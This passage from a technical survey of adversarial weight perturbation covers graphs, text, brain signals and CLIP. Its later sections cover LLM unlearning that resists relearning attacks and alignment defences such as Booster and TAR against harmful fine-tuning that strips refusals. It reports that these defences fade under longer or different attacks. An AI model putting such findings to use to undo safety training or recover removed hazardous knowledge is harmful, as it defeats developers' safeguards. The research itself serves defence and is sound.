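The score of 29.18% barely varied over 200 runs, so those networks probably assigned every paper to the largest class. Weighting prevented this, and adding truncation raised the score by at most about one more point, although truncation alone had worked on the toy problem. Shifting only the last layer never raised accuracy noticeably above the baseline. Using five gradient steps for the shift instead of one didn't help either, which matches the results on images.

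The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Wu, Bojchevski and Huang extend the bound for SAM to nodes in a single graph, where examples are not independent, and use it to argue that larger shifts should improve generalization. But the worst-case loss in the bound also grows with the shift. For a network on Cora with about 92,000 weights and 270 labelled nodes, the complexity term is about 2,000 when the shift has the same length as the weight vector, so this bound is vacuous too.

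They also prove that every minimum of the ordinary loss with positive curvature in all directions remains a minimum of the AWP loss. This depends on using the raw gradient as the shift, since the gradient is zero at a minimum. The image version rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so the theorem does not cover it. Even where the theorem holds, AWP can favour flat minima because it steepens sharp valleys more than gentle ones. Near a minimum with curvature a, the gradient at the shifted weights is 1+a times the ordinary one, so it is twice as large when a is 1 and 101 times as large when a is 100. Training at a given learning rate can therefore settle in the gentle valley but not in the sharp one.

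### Results on natural and attacked graphs

Each result averages 200 runs, with 20 random splits of each graph and 10 initializations per split. On natural graphs, weighted truncated AWP raised the accuracy of a standard graph convolutional network by 1.0 points on Cora and Citeseer and by 0.2 on Polblogs. Without it, the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points on Cora, 1.4 on Citeseer and 0.7 on Polblogs. The average gains are statistically reliable with this many runs, but only the gain on Cora is larger than the typical difference between two runs. Two other network designs gained 0.2 to 1.1 points.

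The attacks change links between nodes, either before training (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion). The next table shows poisoning results for the same network design when the attacker may change 5% of the links. PGD is adapted here to add and delete links, and Metattack searches for the changes that damage training most. Each cell gives accuracy without weight perturbation, then with it.

| Graph | Natural | PGD | Metattack |
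|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.73, 84.66 | 81.26, 82.66 | 78.61, 79.05 |
| Citeseer | 73.03, 74.01 | 72.04, 73.73 | 69.20, 70.50 |
| Polblogs | 95.06, 95.20 | 85.18, 85.73 | 79.74, 80.72 |

The gains under attack are 0.4 to 1.7 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points. On Cora and Citeseer, more than half of each gain could come from the network being about a point better on any graph. The largest improvement, 3.3 points, came from adding weight perturbation to an existing defence on Citeseer, but accuracy without an attack also rose by 2.6 points. The clearest gain in robustness was on Polblogs, where accuracy under an evasion attack on 10% of the links rose from 72.90% to 75.11%, while accuracy without an attack hardly changed.

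Wu, Bojchevski and Huang also computed certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose correct prediction provably survives any change up to a given size. With weight perturbation, it rose for changes to the nodes' features and stayed about the same for changes to the links. So perturbing the weights seems to give some protection against altered features, even without an input adversary.

*CAP* (2021) adversarially perturbs the weights and the node features together during training. However, its purpose is still to reduce ordinary overfitting, which is not the aim of AWP on images.

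### Text: attacks on word embeddings

A word cannot change slightly the way a colour value can, so adversarial training for text usually alters word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. At test time, the attacker instead replaces words with near-synonyms, so any gain in robustness has to carry over to a different kind of attack.

Unlike with images, bounded changes to embeddings tend to improve ordinary accuracy, according to earlier work cited in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023). Inputs and weights are also harder to separate in text, because the embeddings come from a learned matrix. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2021) perturbs that matrix directly, so every occurrence of a word in the batch changes in the same way. In its experiments, this worked better than perturbing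 each occurrence separately.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct comparison in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained text encoder, to classify film-review sentences (SST-2), news articles (AGNEWS) and full film reviews (IMDB). In early experiments, the weight perturbation method used for image models trained slowly and gave poorer robustness. They found that it worked better when combined with perturbed embeddings.

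They combined the two perturbations with FreeLB, a method that attacks the embeddings in several steps and trains on the average gradient from all of them. Each batch goes through ten rounds:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at the current embeddings, and shift each layer a small step uphill.
2. Compute the gradients again at the shifted weights. Add the weight gradient to a running average and use the embedding gradient to move the embeddings uphill.

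After the last round, the optimizer applies the average gradient to the original weights. On images, AWP normally finishes the attack before it shifts the weights, but here attack steps and weight steps alternate. Each weight step is 0.001% of a layer's norm, so ten rounds shift the weights by at most 0.01%, a fiftieth of the usual shift for images.

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The attack is limited in how many words it may replace and how much it may change the meaning. FreeLB++ is a stronger version of FreeLB, and MAWP is the method Xu and colleagues propose.

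| Training | SST-2 | AGNEWS | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.93 | 23.90 | 26.90 |
| PGD on embeddings | 29.37 | 50.03 | 40.73 |
| PGD + AWP | 29.17 | 48.40 | 47.47 |
| FreeLB++ | 33.83 | 47.60 | 48.20 |
| FreeLB + AWP | 35.37 | 51.57 | 49.23 |
| MAWP | 41.47 | 50.70 | 58.40 |

The embedding attack provides most of the robustness. Adding AWP to PGD improved accuracy under attack in only 9 of 18 comparisons, across three datasets and six attack settings. It raised that accuracy by up to 8.9 points on IMDB but lowered it on AGNEWS in five of the six settings. FreeLB with AWP did better than FreeLB++ in 15 of the 18 comparisons, with differences between −1.0 and +4.0 points. Adding AWP changed natural accuracy by about a point at most.

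The results are averages of three runs, reported without a measure of spread. Each attack used 1,000 test examples, so a single score near 35% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Many of the differences are no more than twice that, but the consistent gain over FreeLB++ on SST-2 is unlikely to be pure noise.

MAWP's larger gains probably come partly from its final update, which also subtracts the accumulated uphill shifts from the weights. This amounts to an extra downhill step. FreeLB with AWP lacks this step, so comparing the two methods measures the effect of the step as much as that of the perturbation.

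MAWP also needs two gradient computations per round, while FreeLB++ needs one. With the same number of gradient computations, MAWP with five rounds withstood TextFooler on 36.80% of SST-2 examples, and FreeLB++ with ten rounds on 33.83%. MAWP's lead is therefore about three points, compared with almost nine when both use ten rounds.

A longer run on SST-2 is closer to the original purpose of AWP. With FreeLB++, accuracy under attack fell clearly towards the end of about 40 epochs, as in robust overfitting of image models. With FreeLB combined with AWP, it was still rising after 35 epochs. But the run covered only one dataset and one attack, and few people would fine-tune BERT for that long.

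### Competition practice and measured gains

Many practitioners first encountered AWP through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. *A Journey Through Kaggle Text Data Competitions From 2021 to 2023* (2023) reviewed 27 write-ups by top-three teams in nine competitions and found that five used AWP. These teams reported gains of 0.001 to about 0.01 in cross-validation score, which is measured by repeatedly holding out part of the training data. The gains cannot be averaged because the tasks and metrics differ, and they come only from teams that finished near the top.

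Weights & Biases' *How To Build an Efficient NLP Model* is one competitor's account of a contest on judging arguments in student essays, in which his team finished seventh for accuracy and second for efficiency. He writes that AWP "gave us a huge boost" but needed some tuning and a longer training run, so the boost may not be due to the weight perturbation alone. He credits the winners of an earlier essay competition with bringing AWP to Kaggle, but the review of write-ups mentions earlier use in a contest on the sentiment of tweets.

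In *Enhancing Essay Scoring with Adversarial Weights Perturbation and Metric-specific AttentionPooling*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to grade essays by English learners on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. They applied AWP from the second epoch and describe no attack on the text. The average error was 0.4477 without AWP and 0.4457 with it, a reduction of 0.4%. Changing how the model pools its features made almost the same difference, and swapping the pretrained encoder changed the error by up to five times as much.

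The comparison used five-fold cross-validation without repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the 0.002 gain is larger than the effect of changing the random seed. A gain this small can still matter in a competition where the leading teams' scores are close. The gain is in ordinary accuracy, and the experiment did not test robustness to altered text.

### Brain signals: an ablation with both adversaries

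Brain–computer interfaces classify electrical signals from electrodes on the scalp, for example to infer which hand a person is imagining moving. In *SAFE* (2026), Jia, Chen and Wu train such a classifier by federated learning, in which each person's device trains its own copy of the network and a server averages the copies' weights. This keeps each person's recordings private.

Each device attacks its signals with a single gradient step, then shifts the weights by up to 1% of their norm and updates them using the gradient at the shifted point. With a one-step input attack, AWP adds a third gradient computation to the usual two, or about 50% more work. With a ten-step attack, it adds 9%. The method also uses local normalization, which computes the mean and spread of the signals from each batch instead of using shared averages.

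Jia and colleagues tested every combination of the three components on two datasets. MI1 has six imagined movements to tell apart, and in ERP1 the task is to detect whether a signal is a response to a target. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the classes, first without AWP and then with it. White-box attackers know the network's weights.

| Other components | MI1, natural | MI1, white-box | ERP1, natural | ERP1, white-box |
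|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.53, 35.59 | 10.28, 13.95 | 77.15, 80.16 | 67.04, 70.43 |
| Input attack | 26.11, 25.63 | 20.27, 20.21 | 79.19, 79.93 | 72.62, 73.53 |
| Local normalization | 42.27, 41.89 | 12.94, 15.64 | 81.23, 81.66 | 70.95, 71.47 |
| Both | 40.71, 41.86 | 25.04, 27.75 | 80.44, 81.62 | 73.78, 75.11 |

When added to the input attack and local normalization, AWP raises robust accuracy by 2.7 points on MI1 and 1.3 on ERP1, and natural accuracy by more than a point on each. The input attack matters more, raising robust accuracy by 12 points when added to local normalization on MI1. AWP gives no gain on MI1 when the input attack is used without local normalization. That network barely exceeds 20% accuracy under attack, while guessing among the six classes would score 16.7%, so it may have learned too little for a flatter loss to help.

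With AWP alone, measured accuracy on unaltered signals stayed the same on MI1 and rose by three points on ERP1, although the paper's text describes a considerable drop.

The scores are averages over five random seeds, with no spread reported. AWP improved white-box accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, so it probably has a small positive effect. It is less certain how well this would carry over to new users, because each dataset has only ten people and the full method's natural accuracy on MI1 ranged from 24% for one person to 58% for another.

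## What does weight perturbation do when large pretrained models are fine-tuned?

Researchers perturb weights for two purposes when they fine-tune a large pretrained model (train it further on a new task). One is to help the model withstand altered inputs, as in adversarial training on images. The other is to protect it from later changes to its weights, because further training can wear away a language model's refusals or bring back knowledge that its developers removed. The evidence on altered inputs is thin, mainly from one set of experiments on a vision–language model. Perturbation slows the damage from later weight changes, but the protection fades as the further training continues.

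### Fine-tuning CLIP to resist altered images

CLIP is a vision–language model that classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate but leaves it with no resistance to attack. Adversarial fine-tuning adds resistance but lowers accuracy, including on sketches and other images unlike the training images. Chopra and colleagues try to avoid this loss with a method called GRACE.

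GRACE freezes CLIP's weights and trains only adapters. For each weight matrix W₀, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W₀, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The weight perturbation is another product of the same kind:

$$W=W_0+BA+B_vA_v$$

Each training step attacks the images with PGD-10 at a bound of 4/255, then takes gradient steps on B_v and A_v that raise the loss on the attacked images. The update to A and B minimizes

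$$L(w)+\lambda_1\,\rho(w+v)+\lambda_2\sqrt{|\det G|}$$

where L is the loss on natural images, ρ is the adversarial loss and v stands for the shifts B_vA_v in all layers. G is a 3×3 table of similarities between three versions of an image's features: natural, attacked, and computed with the shifted weights. The last term is the volume of the box that the three feature vectors span, so it shrinks as they come together.

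AWP limits the perturbation to the same relative size in every layer, while GRACE varies the perturbation's rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's weights. GRACE estimates each layer's curvature from squared gradients and gives the highest rank, up to 4, to the fifth of layers with the highest curvature. Curvature varied more than tenfold across CLIP's layers and was highest in the middle and later ones. GRACE never perturbed the first four layers or the last.

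The table gives accuracy for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier adversarial fine-tuning methods. The shifted images come from three variants of ImageNet, one of which consists of sketches.

| Training | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted, natural | Shifted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 63.35 | 0.00 | 55.58 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86 | 0.00 | 55.98 | 0.00 |
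| TeCoA | 52.54 | 24.40 | 37.18 | 17.26 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20 | 26.80 | 41.63 | 18.87 |
| GRACE | 74.21 | 25.44 | 54.41 | 20.55 |

GRACE is 16 points more accurate than PMG-AFT on natural ImageNet images but 1.4 points less robust on attacked ones. It is 1.7 points more robust on the shifted images and 0.9 points less robust on eight other datasets. With a larger CLIP model, GRACE again has much higher natural accuracy on ImageNet and slightly lower robustness.

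The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points in adversarial accuracy is harder to interpret because it comes from an average that includes accuracy on unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. The original CLIP scores 8.8% on this average, although it withstands almost no attacks.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the weight perturbation. In the ablation, adding the perturbed loss to plain adapter training raised the mixed average from 8.2% to 22.2%. But this loss perturbs the images as well as the weights, so the rise includes the effect of adversarial training. Adapters trained with TeCoA, which has no weight perturbation, reached 22.5% on the same average, against 22.4% for GRACE. TeCoA's natural accuracy was 14 points lower, but GRACE also trains on natural images directly, which could account for much of that difference.

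The cleanest evidence comes from varying the maximum rank of the weight perturbation. Increasing it from 2 to 4 to 8 raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 23.1% to 25.4% to 26.8%, while natural accuracy fell from 74.3% to 73.7%. A stronger perturbation therefore seems to add robustness, but there was no run without weight perturbation that kept everything else the same.

The robustness figures may also be too high, because Chopra and colleagues tested only with the AutoAttack component that raises the cross-entropy loss. In Ye and colleagues' rerun, that test overstated AWP's gain.

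They also report that GRACE leaves the loss flatter than ordinary fine-tuning does, but adversarial training alone (TeCoA) produces most of the flattening. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 2.2 times GRACE's after ordinary fine-tuning and only 1.1 times GRACE's after TeCoA.

### Perturbing adapters instead of all the weights

A low-rank perturbation searches a much smaller space. A typical weight matrix in this CLIP model has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 weights, while two thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 numbers between them. How much this restricts the adversary depends on the gradient. Let the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix have singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure its strength along independent directions. To a first approximation, the worst shift of length r raises the loss by

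$$r\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+\cdots}\quad\text{(any shift)},\qquad r\sqrt{s_1^2+\cdots+s_k^2}\quad\text{(rank at most }k)$$

If the gradient's singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 1, an unrestricted shift raises the loss by 3.87r and a rank-2 shift raises it by 3.61r, so the restriction weakens the adversary only slightly. It weakens the adversary much more when the gradient is spread evenly over hundreds of directions.

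Another option is to apply ordinary AWP to the adapter matrices themselves. Shifting B by E_B and A by E_A changes the full weight matrix by

$$(B+E_B)(A+E_A)-BA=E_BA+BE_A+E_BE_A$$

so the effect of a shift in one matrix depends on the current size of the other. LoRA usually starts with B at zero. At that point, shifting A alone does nothing, and a limit relative to the norm of B allows B no shift at all. The perturbation would therefore be absent at the start of training and grow with the adapter. GRACE avoids this by giving the perturbation its own pair of matrices.

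Fine-tuning also changes the PAC-Bayesian argument, because the pretrained weights are a natural centre for the prior. GRACE's weights ended up 9% of the pretrained norm away from their starting point, compared with 47% for TeCoA. With the same noise, GRACE's KL divergence from a prior centred on the pretrained weights is about 120 times smaller than from one centred at zero. That would lower the complexity term by a factor of 11, far too little to bring a term of 8,500 below 1.

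Perturbing only adapters flattens the loss only in directions that the adapters can reach. This matters little for altered images, since the attacker cannot change the weights, but it matters a great deal when the threat is further training, because someone with the whole model can change weights that the defence never perturbed.

### Language models and altered text

Work on making large language models robust to altered text has mostly perturbed embeddings rather than weights. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) add adversarial training to LoRA and other methods that train few parameters, to help models handle typos, swapped words and unfamiliar sources when training data is scarce. One version trains on worst-case shifts of the embeddings, another chooses among character edits, and a third chooses among rewordings written by a language model.

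Worst-case weight shifts are preferred to random noise because a random shift of the same size barely changes the loss. The reported gains are larger for adapters than for full fine-tuning on the same small, noisy datasets.

No published study seems to combine worst-case weight perturbation with adversarial training on inputs for a large language model. The closest evidence is still the 2022 work on BERT, where weight perturbation added only a few points.

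### Unlearning that survives relearning

Unlearning is training that removes particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private data or dangerous technical information. It uses a forget set of texts that represent the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that represents everything else. The removal is often shallow, and much of the knowledge returns after a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the model on a small part of the forget set.

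Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an adversary that shifts the weights. Their objective is

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le r}\ \ell_f(w+v)+\lambda\,\ell_r(w)$$

where ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten the forget set and ℓ_r is low when it still performs well on the retain set. The worst shift v is the one that best undoes the forgetting. They approximate it with one step along the gradient of ℓ_f, as in SAM, and compute the update from the forget loss at w+v and the retain loss at w. To first order, this adds r‖∇ℓ_f(w)‖ to the forget loss, so training settles where small weight changes restore little.

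They tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights, using a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge. Guessing among the four options gives an error rate of 75%, so a rate near that suggests the model has forgotten the material. General ability is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a standard unlearning method, and the relearning columns give results for the strongest attack of each type.

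| Unlearning method | General ability | Error before relearning | Error after relearning, more text | Error after relearning, more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 74 | 37 | 37 |
| NPO + random weight noise | 41 | 74 | 41 | 42 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46 | 74 | 40 | 43 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 74 | 45 | 59 |
| RMU | 57 | 66 | 36 | 36 |
| RMU + SAM | 57 | 66 | 40 | 41 |

Without a weight perturbation, relearning restores nearly all the unlearned knowledge. SAM helps considerably when the attacker repeats a few texts many times, but less when the attacker has more texts. As in adversarial training on images, worst-case weight perturbation works better than random noise.

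SAM itself lowers general ability by at most two points here. The larger loss comes from the unlearning method. NPO leaves the model at 44% on MMLU, while RMU, which changes only three of the model's 32 layers, leaves it at 57%. However, RMU is much easier to reverse, with or without SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker being able to change every layer, while RMU changes only three. When they kept RMU's updates in the same three layers but perturbed the first seven, the model resisted relearning better than when they perturbed only the three.

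On a second benchmark, the model had to forget the Harry Potter books. NPO lowered its score on related knowledge it was supposed to retain from 67.0 to 34.7, and adding SAM left that score at 35.5. Verbatim recall of the books was 99.6 before unlearning. After relearning, it was 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. A perturbation ten times as large lowered recall after relearning to 53.0 but also lowered the retained knowledge score to 23.9. The useful range of perturbation sizes is narrow, as it is for γ in adversarial training.

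The perturbation is also very small compared with what an attacker can do. Its standard radius is 0.01 for the whole network. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a single step of Adam, a common optimizer, moves each weight by up to about 0.00001. Over 7 billion weights, that can add up to a distance of about 0.85, or 85 times the radius. The protection must therefore come from a flat region that extends well beyond the radius searched during training, and the objective doesn't ensure that it extends far enough. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to removing hallucinations from models that handle both images and text.

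### Simulating a harmful update

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data have a related problem. Even a small share of harmful examples in that data can make the model answer requests it used to refuse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, try to prevent this while the company is still training the model to refuse, before any customer data arrives. They minimize

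$$f(w)+\lambda\Big[h(w)-h\Big(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\Big)\Big]$$

where f is the loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and h is the loss on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. A low h means that the model readily gives harmful answers. The bracket is the amount by which one simulated step of harmful training would lower h.

AWP moves the weights uphill on the loss that training is meant to keep low, whereas Booster moves them downhill on a loss that training is meant to keep from falling. Both penalize a gradient, since the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖. Suppose h is 2.0 with gradient norm 3 at one setting of the weights, and 1.5 with gradient norm 0.5 at another. With α = 0.1, a harmful step lowers h by about 0.3 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The penalty therefore favours the second setting, even though its harmful loss is already lower.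 This matches the measurements, in which the harmful loss of Booster's models started fairly low and then fell slowly during harmful fine-tuning.

Computing the exact gradient would need second derivatives, so Huang and colleagues drop them, as SAM and AWP do. Each step then needs three gradient computations instead of one. Training the model to refuse took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but the company does this training only once.

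They aligned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, using LoRA adapters and then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unseen malicious requests that the model answered unsafely, for different proportions of harmful data in the fine-tuning set. Vaccine, an earlier defence by the same group, applies worst-case shifts to the model's internal embeddings instead of its weights.

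| Alignment method | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 61.7 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 25.5 |

Booster cuts the share of unsafe answers to a quarter when 10% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, and to less than half when 20% is. The protection also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, Booster's model gave unsafe answers to 50.9% of the requests, compared with 75.3% for ordinary alignment. The protection also depends on the customer's task, and when that task was following general instructions, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

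Accuracy on the customers' own tasks did not fall, and with no harmful data it was 11 points higher than after ordinary alignment. But the experiments do not include a broad test such as MMLU, so it is unknown whether general ability fell. Too large a step size can also increase harmful output. At α = 0.5, five times the default, the harmful share was 72.4%, more than twice as high as with no defence.

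### Later tests of the protection

Huang and colleagues drew the harmful examples for training and for the attack from the same dataset, so the simulated step predicts the real one well. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences of this kind were tested with the same advantage, and that nobody has systematically tested them on harmful data from other sources.

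*Panacea* (2025) found that two earlier defences, RepNoise (which turns the model's internal representation of harmful text into noise) and Vaccine, failed once the harmful fine-tuning ran for more steps. *Antibody* (2026) points out that protection added during alignment cannot adapt to what a customer does later.

Simulating a longer attack is an obvious response. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) does this by minimizing

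$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(w))\big]$$

where a(w) is the set of weights after a simulated attack a, and L_TR is low if the model is still safe at those weights. The original version simulates 64 optimizer steps instead of Booster's one. In *TamperBench* (2026), a replication of TAR against five attacks from its own paper gave a harmfulness score only modestly lower than the undefended model's, at an average of 0.717 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another codebase's version of TAR simulates a single step, so results under the same name may describe quite different defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire, and its title gives the conclusion.

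Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined Booster's simulated step with Vaccine's embedding shifts, which takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary alignment. After harmful fine-tuning, the combined method had the lowest score from an automatic content checker, while the model trained with Booster on its own refused most often, at 50%. They suggest that embedding shifts mainly affect how harmful the answers are, while weight perturbation mainly affects whether the model refuses. But they used ten prompts and one run per method, which they acknowledge is too little to settle this. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

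### Why resisting weight changes is different from a smaller gap

Relearning and harmful fine-tuning experiments test these defences by changing the weights but not the inputs, then counting wrong or unsafe answers, so they do not measure the robust generalization gap. A model could keep refusing a request after further training and still comply when the request is slightly reworded.

AWP shifts the weights only to improve generalization, so γ can be whatever works best on new images. In Fan and colleagues' objective and in Booster, the shift represents a change an attacker will really make, and the attacker does not have to stay within the radius. These two methods also flatten the forget loss or the harmful loss rather than the adversarial loss, and a flat harmful loss does not show whether the adversarial loss is flat.

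In one experiment on altered inputs, Fan and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the unlearned model reveal the forgotten knowledge. These prompts sharply reduced the forgetting achieved by NPO but had no effect when NPO was combined with SAM or random weight noise. This may be because the perturbed versions also changed the first few words of the model's answers, which plain NPO hardly changed. The result is evidence that weight perturbation can help against altered text, but it covers only one model and one type of attack, and does not compare prompts seen in training with new ones.

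The GRACE experiments do not measure the gap either, since they report robust accuracy only on test images. It would be simple to measure by training the same CLIP adapters on attacked images with and without the weight perturbation, keeping the other loss terms fixed, and running the full AutoAttack on both training and test images.
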